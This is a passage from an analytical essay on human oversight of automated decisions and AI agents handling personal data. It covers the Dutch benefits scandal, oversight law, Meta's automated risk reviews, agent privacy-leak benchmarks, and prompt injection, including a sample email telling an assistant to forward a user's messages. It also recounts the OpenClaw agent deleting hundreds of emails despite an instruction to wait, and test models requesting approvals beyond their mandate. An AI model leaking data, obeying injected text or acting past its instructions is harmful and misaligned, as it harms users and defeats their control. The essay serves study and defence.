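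The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Reviewers who knew this could have discounted the score or objected to the model. Reviewers who weren't given the reasons for a score could only search the file for problems, which years of childcare invoices often contain. Suppose that 30% of all applications have a small gap in the paperwork. Reviewers would then find a gap in about 30% of the flagged files even if the model had picked them at random, and each gap would seem to show that the model was right to flag the file.

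Officials had separately decided to interpret the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, which could ruin a family. In some fraud investigations, officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, without first assessing each family.

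A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as tax officials. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

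It is hard to say how much of this harm the model caused, since many of the parents came under suspicion in other ways. Reviewers might have stopped the discrimination if they had known the reasons for the scores, but parents with a missing receipt would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule, which reviewers of individual files could not change.

### Oversight that legitimises a bad system

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect, because they tend to follow bad advice from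 algorithms and overrule good advice.

If reviewers can't catch the errors, a promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the software blamed its users. The chief had separately admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Detectives should have checked the match properly, but they didn't make the decision to use such a system.

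Green also finds a contradiction in the reasoning behind some of these policies. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a risk score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be reliable enough to influence them.

Green would shift the main check from individual decisions to the decision to adopt a system. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. This would have suited Robodebt because its central fault was the same in every case. But Robodebt did go before ministers, and an official misled the people preparing the proposal. Institutional review depends on honest information as much as individual review does, and an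 agency can treat a written justification as a formality.

The evidence against individual reviewers is also less one-sided than Green's summary suggests. In a 2020 study that Green cites, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues examined a tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the tool show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They could also see the family's records and what the caller had alleged, so they had something to compare the score with.

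### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's interests, usually by letting them contest the decision and have a human review it.

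European regulators have said that an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "approve" as a token gesture. The EU's Court of Justice applied the rule more widely in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

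The UK relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The act allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, but largely leaves regulators and courts to decide what "meaningful" means.

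California's privacy regulator has more specific rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027. They cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. Human involvement exempts a decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The article also names automation bias as a danger overseers should be aware of. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority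 and support. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

How often a reviewer disagrees with the machine is a poor test, on its own, of whether the review is real, although some guidance suggests using it. Green notes that European and British regulators have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too routinely. But if a model is right 98% of the time, an excellent reviewer will agree with it about 98% of the time, nearly as often as a reviewer who accepts every output without opening a file.

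### Conditions for a useful check

Reviewers need to know why the system reached its result, and they need evidence from outside it. The Dutch officials could not see the reasons for a result, whereas the Allegheny staff could compare the score with other records. An explanation helps when it makes checking easier than redoing the whole task, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, but explanations can also increase misplaced trust. A reviewer can check a list of fortnightly earnings against payslips, but can do very little with a statement that 40 factors contributed to a score.

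Reviewers have to maintain their competence. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals must maintain pathologists' own skill at reading samples even when AI handles most of the volume, because people cannot oversee work they can no longer do. One way to maintain skill is to have reviewers record their own decision on some cases before they see the machine's. This gives them practice and reduces over-reliance on the machine, though it takes longer.

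A reviewer who has to clear 300 files in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each, which is not enough to read a year of childcare invoices. None of the four legal regimes sets a minimum time per case, but even a reviewer with full authority and excellent training can do little in 84 seconds.

Reviewers need more than an override button to have authority over automated decisions. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. This is sensible because overrides are often wrong, but staff who have to give reasons only when they disagree with the system will learn to agree with it. An organisation could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals. Reviewers also need a way to report that a rule itself is wrong, and someone senior must be obliged to answer.

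Feedback is the condition that organisations are most likely to neglect, and none of these laws clearly requires telling individual reviewers which of their decisions turned out to be wrong. Successful appeals can provide feedback if the results reach the reviewers who made the original decisions. Organisations can also plant known errors among the real files, much as airports add images of weapons to X-ray scans to test their screeners. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, the organisation should not count on them to catch most real ones. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, so organisations should tell reviewers straight afterwards which errors were planted.

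An organisation that cannot meet these conditions for every case may do better to review fewer cases. The reviewer with 300 files could examine one in ten for 14 minutes each, which would expose a systematic fault quickly. If averaging had produced a false debt in even a third of cases, a proper check of 30 Robodebt files would have found about ten false debts on the first day. Sampling would miss most isolated errors, however, so people would still need an easy way to appeal, and decisions that could do irreversible harm would still need individual review.

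## AI models that judge privacy questions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take the circumstances of a case into account. People who argued about safeguards and staff used to assume that only humans could do this and that machines apply fixed rules. A hospital can give a model a letter about a patient's depression, explain who wants to see it (an employer, for example) and why, and ask whether to send it, without first writing a rule about depression or employers. The answer may be wrong, but it can depend on details that a filter counting rows would ignore.

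If AI models could answer privacy questions reliably, organisations could automate some of the decisions that the understanding-first position reserves for staff. Meta already uses AI for the first pass in most of its product risk reviews, and researchers have tested how well models choose which personal details to share.

### Learned responses and the regress of rules

Kant's regress of rules, in which applying each rule requires another, ends only when somebody sees that a case fits. A language model learns to respond from a vast number of examples. When it labels "vegetarian, no onions" as a possible sign of religion, it relies on that training rather than on a further rule about onions. The computer follows exact steps, but they are arithmetic and contain no definition of sensitive data. The regress therefore stops in a model much as it does in a trained clerk, and Kant's argument alone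 gives no reason to think that a machine cannot apply a general term to a new case.

A model can pass its tests and still have learned the wrong rule, like Wittgenstein's pupil, who seemed to have learned to add two but wrote 1004 after 1000. A model that correctly withheld diagnoses from employers in thousands of test letters may have learned to withhold them from employers, or from anyone with a company email address. The test results fit both rules, so nobody will know which one it learned until a company's own doctor asks for a record to treat an employee. New recruits sometimes learn the wrong rule too, but colleagues usually notice within a few cases, whereas a model can repeat the error in thousands of cases before anyone looks.

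Fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, can also make a model mishandle privacy questions it used to get right. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning for helpfulness can lead a model to bring up stored details where they do not belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An organisation that fine-tunes a model after testing it has to test it again.

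OpenAI wants its models to rely more on judgement. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants them to behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and arranged the rest under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Instructions are still ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want, and OpenAI continues to set firm boundaries.

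H. L. A. Hart recommended a similar mixture of fixed rules and flexible standards for the law. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. Knowing why they matter is close to what Alison Hills means by understanding, which carries over to new cases.

The revision describes OpenAI's aims for its models and is not evidence that the models meet them. It also makes their behaviour harder to predict from the document. A reader can tell that a rule blocking files with more than 100 rows will block a file with 101, but can't work out from the word "care" what a model will do with a patient's letter. An organisation that relies on a model's judgement has to test the model to find out how it behaves.

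### Meta's automated reviews

Until 2025, Meta's staff carried out nearly all its reviews of whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. In May that year, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* described internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms that it has met those requirements, and can then launch. Human reviewers still assess some projects, such as those that involve new risks, but this is no longer the default, and the product team decides when to involve them. Previously, reviewers had to approve a feature before it could reach users.

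The new process therefore depends on the product team's understanding both when it fills in the questionnaire and when it decides whether to ask for human review. A team that does not realise that GPS coordinates can reveal visits to a cancer clinic will report that its project uses no health data, and the AI will assess the project from an inaccurate description. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

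Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the decisions that no person had reviewed. The documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. This does not quite contradict Meta's reply, because even sensitive areas include trivial changes, such as moving a button on a parental controls page, but somebody has to decide which changes are trivial. Meta's headquarters in Ireland was to keep responsibility for decisions about products and data in the European Union.

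The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, published a much harsher assessment that September. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that identifying new risks is a major purpose of a risk assessment, and that AI cannot do this because it can only reproduce patterns from its training. They add that a system trained on Meta's past decisions would learn Meta's past tolerance for harm.

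The first objection is too strong. A language model learns from far more than one company's files, so it may well raise a risk that Meta's reviewers never recorded, though testing is needed to find out how often. The second objection would hold even for a perfect AI, because an AI that accurately imitated bad decisions would make bad decisions too, but it also applies to people. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji themselves describe an internal document that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and Meta's lawyers, policy staff, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved it.

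In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reports that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, said technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the cuts seemed to fall on the teams responsible for Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which requires independent audits every other year until 2039. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) reports that Meta would not say how many people it had laid off or how many still worked on privacy compliance. A spokesperson said the restructuring reflected the programme's maturity.

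In March 2026, Meta described the new system more fully in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Protti says that AI fills in forms, finds the legal requirements that apply, and scans proposals and code while engineers are still writing them. In most cases, AI makes a first pass, and experts check it for accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. This sounds like more human checking than the instant decisions of 2025 involved, but Protti does not say whether experts check every result or only a sample. He also gives no figures to support his statement that "the results are clear".

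The difference between checking everything and checking a sample is large at Meta's scale. Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports an average of 1,800 reviews a month. If AI settled 90% of them, people would see about 180. When a new kind of product falls outside the existing requirements, senior experts decide the important questions, and Meta turns their decisions into requirements for later products. This uses scarce expertise efficiently, and it works as long as somebody notices when a later product differs from the one the experts had in mind.

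### When triage catches more harm

Letting AI clear most changes can reduce harm, even if it sometimes clears a harmful one, because it gives reviewers more time for the rest. Sorting cases in this way is called triage. Suppose a company makes 20,000 changes a year, about as many as Meta reviews, and 200 of them would harm users. If reviewers check every change, they are overloaded and catch only 60% of the harmful ones, so they miss 80.

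The company then lets AI clear 18,000 changes and send the other 2,000 to the reviewers. The AI wrongly clears 20 of the 200 harmful changes (10%). The reviewers now have time to read properly and catch 80% of the remaining 180, so they miss 36. The company therefore misses 56 harmful changes instead of 80, although no person has looked at most of its changes.

If the AI wrongly clears 25% of the harmful changes, the advantage disappears. Fifty get past the AI, the reviewers miss 30 of the other 150, and the total missed is 80 again. In general, if the AI wrongly clears a share *f* of the harmful changes and reviewers catch a share *c* of those they see, the company catches (1 − *f*) × *c* of all harmful changes. That is 72% in the first case and 60% in the second.

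All of the gain comes from the reviewers' extra time. If the company cuts jobs until the remaining reviewers are as overloaded as before, they will again catch only 60% of the harmful changes they see. With an AI that wrongly clears 10% of harmful changes, the company misses 92 (20 cleared by the AI and 72 missed by reviewers), which is worse than having no AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened at Meta, because it has published neither its error rates nor the size of the remaining team.

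Auditing the cleared changes may not settle the matter either, because so few of them are harmful. In the first case, 20 of the 18,000 cleared changes are harmful, and an auditor who checked 500 at random without error would have a 57% chance of finding none of them. If the AI had wrongly cleared 50, the point at which triage stops helping, that chance would still be 24%. A clean audit would therefore be weak evidence that the triage was working.

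A more informative test would be to submit 100 made-up proposals that experts know to be harmful. An AI with a 10% error rate would clear about ten of them, and one with a 25% error rate about 25. Meta's Privacy Red Team, which tries to get round the company's controls, could run such a test. But the proposals would contain only harms that somebody had thought of, so the true error rate could be higher.

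### Reviews that follow settled rules

Much of the work in a company review requires no judgement of context. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) argues that software could take over many of the reviews that companies require before they buy or build a system. Canale generated 300 fictional projects, each with a file of contracts, designs and test results. Three AI models took each project through five or six reviews, such as legal, security and compliance. For each review the model had to choose one of five outcomes, from approval to refusal, list the problems and the actions needed, and quote its evidence.

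Gemini 3.8 Flash met every requirement in 95% of the reviews, GPT-5.6 Luna in 83% and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in 74%. Errors add up over a project's reviews, so only 77%, 42% and 25% of projects, respectively, had no failed review. Most failures concerned the quotations, and all three models chose the right outcome at least 95% of the time. But GPT-5.6 Luna once approved a legal review even though the project had no data-processing agreement, the contract that governs what a supplier may do with personal data.

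An ordinary program got all 1,700 reviews right. Canale had supplied the rules and the key facts in a form that software could read, so the program only had to apply the rules to the facts. If the rules and facts are that clear, an organisation should use ordinary software, which is consistent and easy to inspect. A language model may be more useful for finding the facts in a pile of documents or for cases that the rules do not settle, but the experiment did not test either use.

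Canale also lists the features that make reviews suitable for automation and the conditions that can make automation fail. The table adds an invented privacy example for each.

| What makes a review suitable | What can defeat automation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of file and decision keep coming up | Staff know important facts that are not in any record the software can open | A clerk knows that a patient's violent ex-husband works in the records office |
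| Written policies state the rules and who may decide | The rules conflict, or the decision is a matter of discretion | One policy says to delete a file, and another says to keep it for a lawsuit |
| Each review passes a record to the next | Teams repeat work or lose it on the way | A lawyer approves a transfer if the names come out, but the engineer sees only the approval |
| There are many similar cases | There are few cases, or the policy changes often | A charity shares data with researchers twice a year |
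| People can check whether a review was good | The check rewards the format of an answer instead of its content | An impact assessment fills every box and omits the main risk |

Neither people nor AI models can reliably judge a project when they lack relevant information. Canale made two versions of one project with identical text in all 26 Word documents. A separate data file gave the supplier checks a different status in each version, which changed the right outcome from approval to rework. No reviewer who saw only the Word documents could have been right about both.

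The Afghan spreadsheet posed the same problem. Its visible rows would have looked the same with or without the thousands of other names in the file, so an AI reviewer that received only a picture of the screen would probably have approved it. A human or AI reviewer with access to the whole file could have found the other names.

Automating most cases also saves less work than it seems to, because the cases left for people tend to be the slow ones. This is another reason a company that automates 90% of its reviews cannot safely cut 90% of its reviewers. For example, if people keep 20% of the cases and these take twice the average time, they still do 40% of the original work. If each case then takes 50% longer, perhaps because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the software did, they do 60%.

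### How well models choose what to disclose

Several research teams have tested models on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flows according to the norms of its social setting. They typically give a model personal facts and a task, then count how often it passes on facts it should have withheld.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the most up-to-date of these tests, AgentCIScope, for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending messages. They tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks involving invented data in applications such as Gmail, Slack and a calendar. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to email an engineering manager about the status of each job candidate. The files include one candidate's disclosure of a minor criminal conviction from 2017. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included the conviction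 in the email, although the manager was entitled to know only about the candidates' progress and qualifications.

The agents completed at least 93.8% of their tasks, but they often disclosed information they should have withheld. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, did so in 32.5% of tasks, and the worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 94.4%. GPT-6 Astra did so in 36.9% or 45.0%, depending on the software that connected it to the applications. When the researchers ran every task five times, the best agent leaked information at least once in 46.0% of tasks.

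These figures greatly overstate how often the agents would leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which a trial agent had leaked, and had a model reword the instructions to make leaks more likely without asking for protected information. The recruiting instructions asked for the source's own wording on anything that affected a candidate's standing, and an open background check arguably does. A tactful assistant would have written that screening was not yet complete and left out the conviction. The results are better for comparing agents than for estimating everyday risk, but they show that the best current models can miss the difference between saying that a check is incomplete and disclosing a conviction.

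The agents protected some kinds of data much better than others. On average they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers that they should have withheld, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Models seem better at recognising data that is sensitive almost everywhere than data whose sensitivity depends on who is asking. A simple filter can already find credit-card numbers, so an organisation that wants a model to supply judgement needs it most for the kinds of data these agents protected worst.

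#### Errors that build up

A model that rarely leaks personal information in a single message can still reveal a lot of it over time. *CIMemories*, a study by researchers at Meta (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), used ten invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each. The researchers put these facts into a model's memory and had it write messages for about 45 tasks per person, such as applying for a bank loan. They measured the share of facts that the model revealed at least once where it should not have.

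For GPT-5, the share was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. The share reached 25.1% when the model wrote each message five times, because it leaked different facts on different attempts at the same request. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly revealing a fact in each message, and the chances are independent, it has an 18% chance of revealing that fact at least once in 200 messages.

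This instability removes consistency, one of the main advantages of replacing people with a formula. A language model that weighs context can have the same noise problem as the underwriters in Kahneman's study.

Models that withhold more facts can also leave out ones that the task requires. GPT-4o leaked the fewest, at 14.8%, but passed on only 43.9% of the facts that its tasks required. Qwen-3 32B passed on 57.6% and leaked 69.1%. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told models to take care with privacy, the models tended to share everything or nothing. They could often tell which subject was relevant but not which details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts it needed, along with some that it had no need to know.

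#### Is leaking the price of being useful?

Some researchers think that models better at their tasks inevitably leak more. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) extended the *CIMemories* test to 4,410 scenarios in which two agents talk to each other. Leaks were up to three times as common after six turns as after one. One small Qwen model passed on about 46% of the facts its tasks required and leaked 4.7% of those it should have withheld, while a Llama model passed on about 25% and leaked 0.8%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this link is a structural feature of current systems. *CI-Work*, which tests agents on simulated office work, also found that more useful agents often committed more violations.

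The AgentCIScope results are evidence against a general law linking task completion to leakage. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code completed 97.1% of its tasks and leaked information in 32.5%, while Grok 4.6 completed slightly fewer and leaked in about 88%. *Loose Lips* covers only two families of older open models, so the pattern in its results may not hold for newer ones.

*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents in 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay, using older OpenAI models, and found that protecting privacy could even improve performance. In the paper's running example, a user wants glucose test strips, and the messages that the agent can read also mention a divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing "recently divorced" into the search box or by clicking on a category of divorce-party supplies. In one set of runs on Amazon, agents directly revealed irrelevant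 details 905 times through clicks and other actions and 182 times through typed text, so a reviewer who checked only the text would have missed most of these disclosures.

Telling the agent not to use irrelevant information seemed to increase oversharing, which rose from 58.9% to 86.0% in a small trial with 13 invented users. Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started, a safeguard that does not rely on the model's judgement, raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. The oversharing figures need some caution because Roh and colleagues count details as harmless as a preference for Bluetooth, which many shoppers would want their agent to use.

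### Who decides the right answer

In several of these tests, an AI model decided which disclosures were wrong. In *CIMemories*, GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, even though it was also one of the models under test. It answered as three kinds of person that the privacy researcher Alan Westin had identified in surveys: one who guards privacy closely, a pragmatist, and one who is unconcerned. *CIMemories* used a label only if all three answers agreed. Guo and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in a similar way and also checked the labels against privacy laws.

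A person who reviewed the labels for 50 of the AgentCIScope tasks agreed with 94.3% of the decisions to protect a fact. One disagreement concerned guests' preferences, which the reviewer thought hotel staff could use to improve service. Agents leaked personal preferences more often than any other kind of data, so part of that 84.7% may come from labels that reasonable people would dispute.

People agree much less often when nobody has removed the hard cases. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people compared pairs of messages that AI agents had written, marked any leaks or missing information, and explained their answers. Two people agreed on whether a message contained a leak 78.4% of the time, compared with about 51% expected by chance. They agreed on whether a message left out something relevant 75.8% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 72% because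 people marked only 16.5% of messages as incomplete. The participants had not seen all the material that the agents had, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgement partly defines what a privacy violation is, so a model's labels cannot replace it. They trained small models on people's answers and explanations, and these models then matched human norms better. However, the human judges saw a pair of messages only if three AI models had all found a leak in at least one of the two, so they had little chance to point out leaks that models do not recognise.

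In *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025), Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu argue more broadly that researchers borrow Nissenbaum's theory without adopting its basic principles, which can lead to wrong conclusions. The more recent tests give that view some support. *SPILLage* counts any detail the task does not need as a violation. Under Nissenbaum's theory, whether a disclosure is a violation depends on the norms of the setting, and those norms allow many unnecessary disclosures, such as a patient telling a doctor about a holiday. Westin's three types describe how individuals feel about privacy, whereas Nissenbaum also considers whether a flow of information serves the purposes of medicine, education or friendship.

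Discarding disputed cases leaves another gap, because in Hart's terms it keeps the settled core of a norm and removes the penumbra. The poor results are still informative, since a model that fails on the core is clearly unfit to decide alone. Good results would be less informative, because organisations need judgement mainly for the cases the researchers left out. Tests of those cases would need a different kind of score, such as whether the model identifies questions on which people would disagree and refers them to someone.

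### Competence and accountability

Passing every test would show only that a model is competent. Joseph Weizenbaum and Brian Cantwell Smith were also concerned with who answers for a decision, and that question remains however accurate the model is. Canale, who is keen to automate reviews, similarly says that software needs adequate information and must give valid answers, but also needs authority from the organisation, which remains accountable for what it delegates.

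The experiment shows why a model's authority needs a separate check. The models could ask to approve a project with conditions if a written mandate allowed it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the three, made 864 such requests, of which the test software rejected 466. The rejected requests did no harm because a separate tool enforced the mandate. If the model could have approved projects directly, its accuracy on the final decisions would not have stopped it from exceeding its authority along the way.

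Stacey Brandenburg, a privacy lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that compliance duties will probably fall on the companies that use automated tools, not on those that sell them. Regulators have little precedent for how to treat such tools at a company already under a settlement like Meta's.

An executive can be responsible for a system without seeing each decision, just as the head of a hospital laboratory is responsible for tests that machines run. But the head of a laboratory knows how often the machines are wrong and can take a faulty one out of use. An executive who does not know how many harmful changes an AI reviewer approves can do little to prevent the harm, even if they accept the blame afterwards.

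Companies also lose potential witnesses when they replace human reviewers with AI. The New Mexico judgment against Meta relied partly on employees' warnings that the company could not keep its promises. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji point out that automation removes staff who might push back or become whistleblowers. An AI reviewer could record its objections more consistently than a busy employee would, but the company writes the AI's instructions and controls the records.

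People who remain accountable also need the power to act on what they find. EMARKETER, citing the technology news site The Information, reported in 2025 that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority over decisions to delay launches. If they have lost it, an expert who checks the AI's initial review could find a serious risk and still be unable to delay the launch.

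## AI agents that act on user data

Given a request and access to a person's accounts, an AI agent reads messages and files, chooses its own steps and carries them out, which can include sending or deleting things. For example, if an employee tells an agent at work, "Move my medical appointment and tell my team," the agent has to find the clinic's email, look for free times in the calendar, write to the clinic, update the calendar and message some colleagues. The same request next month could lead to different steps.

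Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Like a member of staff, an agent with permission to open the clinic's email does not necessarily have permission to repeat the contents to eleven colleagues. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which limits what an agent may open, from action control, which limits what it may do and has to operate when the agent acts.

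Agents often leak information while completing a task. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Across 39 series of tasks, the agent had 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, and in 67 of the 87 failures it still completed the task. When asked to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee, the agent revealed a covert investigation to that employee, which a manager who checked only that the meeting was in the calendar would have missed.

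### Why agents mistake data for instructions

An agent that reads a user's email also reads messages from strangers. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides text in a message or other content, and the AI wrongly treats it as an instruction. For example, an email might tell any assistant that reads it to forward the user's recent messages to an outside address. An agent looking for an email from the user's clinic could read this one and obey it, using permissions that the user granted for something else.

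Database engineers had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into the search boxes of websites. They largely solved it by sending the website's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text, and calculates its response from the whole sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to disregard commands inside emails, but unusual wording can defeat this learned tendency.

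Perfectly separating instructions from data would not be enough, because legitimate emails also contain instructions. A clinic may write "reply YES to confirm", and the user would want the agent to do so. A person or a system still has to judge which requests the user would want the agent to follow.

The best models now resist most attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models with their safeguards on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded when a checking mode was on and 19.03% when the model had full access. Repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent tests, so even with no successes across 72 scenarios, the true success rate on new ones could be up to about 4%. The testers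 also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker can keep revising an attack until it works on the current one.

### The OpenClaw deletions

Agents can also do damage when nobody is attacking them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta (Fortune, 2026), connected OpenClaw to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main one.

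Dataconomy reports that the larger inbox triggered a technical process that removed Yue's instruction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so agent software summarises long conversations, and the summary can omit something important. A screenshot reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the agent running a command it had labelled "Nuclear option", to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue was asking the agent what it was doing, but she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

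The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the agent as ignoring the director's commands. That fits her later attempts to stop it, but even a perfectly obedient model would have gone ahead if her earlier instruction to wait was no longer in the text it received.

Yue's instruction protected her only while the agent retained it, much as a staff policy works only while staff remember it. Software outside the model could have blocked each deletion until she pressed a button to approve it. Her weeks of testing were also less reassuring than they seemed, because the test inbox was apparently too small to trigger the process that caused the failure.

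### Narrow permissions

Yue's agent only needed to read her email and make suggestions. If it had been unable to delete anything, forgetting the instruction would have done no harm. Narrow permissions are the simplest safeguard for an agent and usually the best, because they apply regardless of what the agent reads, forgets or misunderstands.

Limiting an agent's permissions does not prevent misuse of the ones it has. An agent that moves clinic appointments has to send messages, and email services usually offer a general permission to send rather than one limited to a single clinic and subject. The riskiest agents have access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these blocks this route for stealing data, but an agent that moves appointments needs all three.

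Narrow permissions also limit what attackers gain if they take over an AI tool. In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company's investigation, summarised in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), a software engineer took part in a fake job interview in September and downloaded an assignment containing malicious code. The hackers used the engineer's device to take control of two more, got into critical wallet tools by 29 October, and started the first transfers with stolen employee credentials. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Binance's internal AI tools helped the hackers reach its wallet engineers' devices.

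People disagree about how much the AI tool mattered in the Binance hack. The security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* in November that it was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed AI. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of five techniques, and its chief executive, Richard Teng, denies that any single mistake or breach was responsible. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also lists the AI tool alongside the interview and a tampered developer tool.

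Both views can be right, because Segal is describing what was new about the theft and Binance is describing what caused it. The hackers also had stolen credentials and a way to replace legitimate software with their own, so they might well have succeeded without the AI tool. The case is good evidence that attackers who get inside an organisation will use its AI tools, but weak evidence that the theft depended on them.

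### Following information to its recipient

*Information-flow control* labels data by source and sensitivity and blocks flows that the labels forbid. Meta's Policy Zones does this in the company's data warehouse. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) showed that people can easily get round written privacy instructions, then built FlowSeal, a version of information-flow control for agents.

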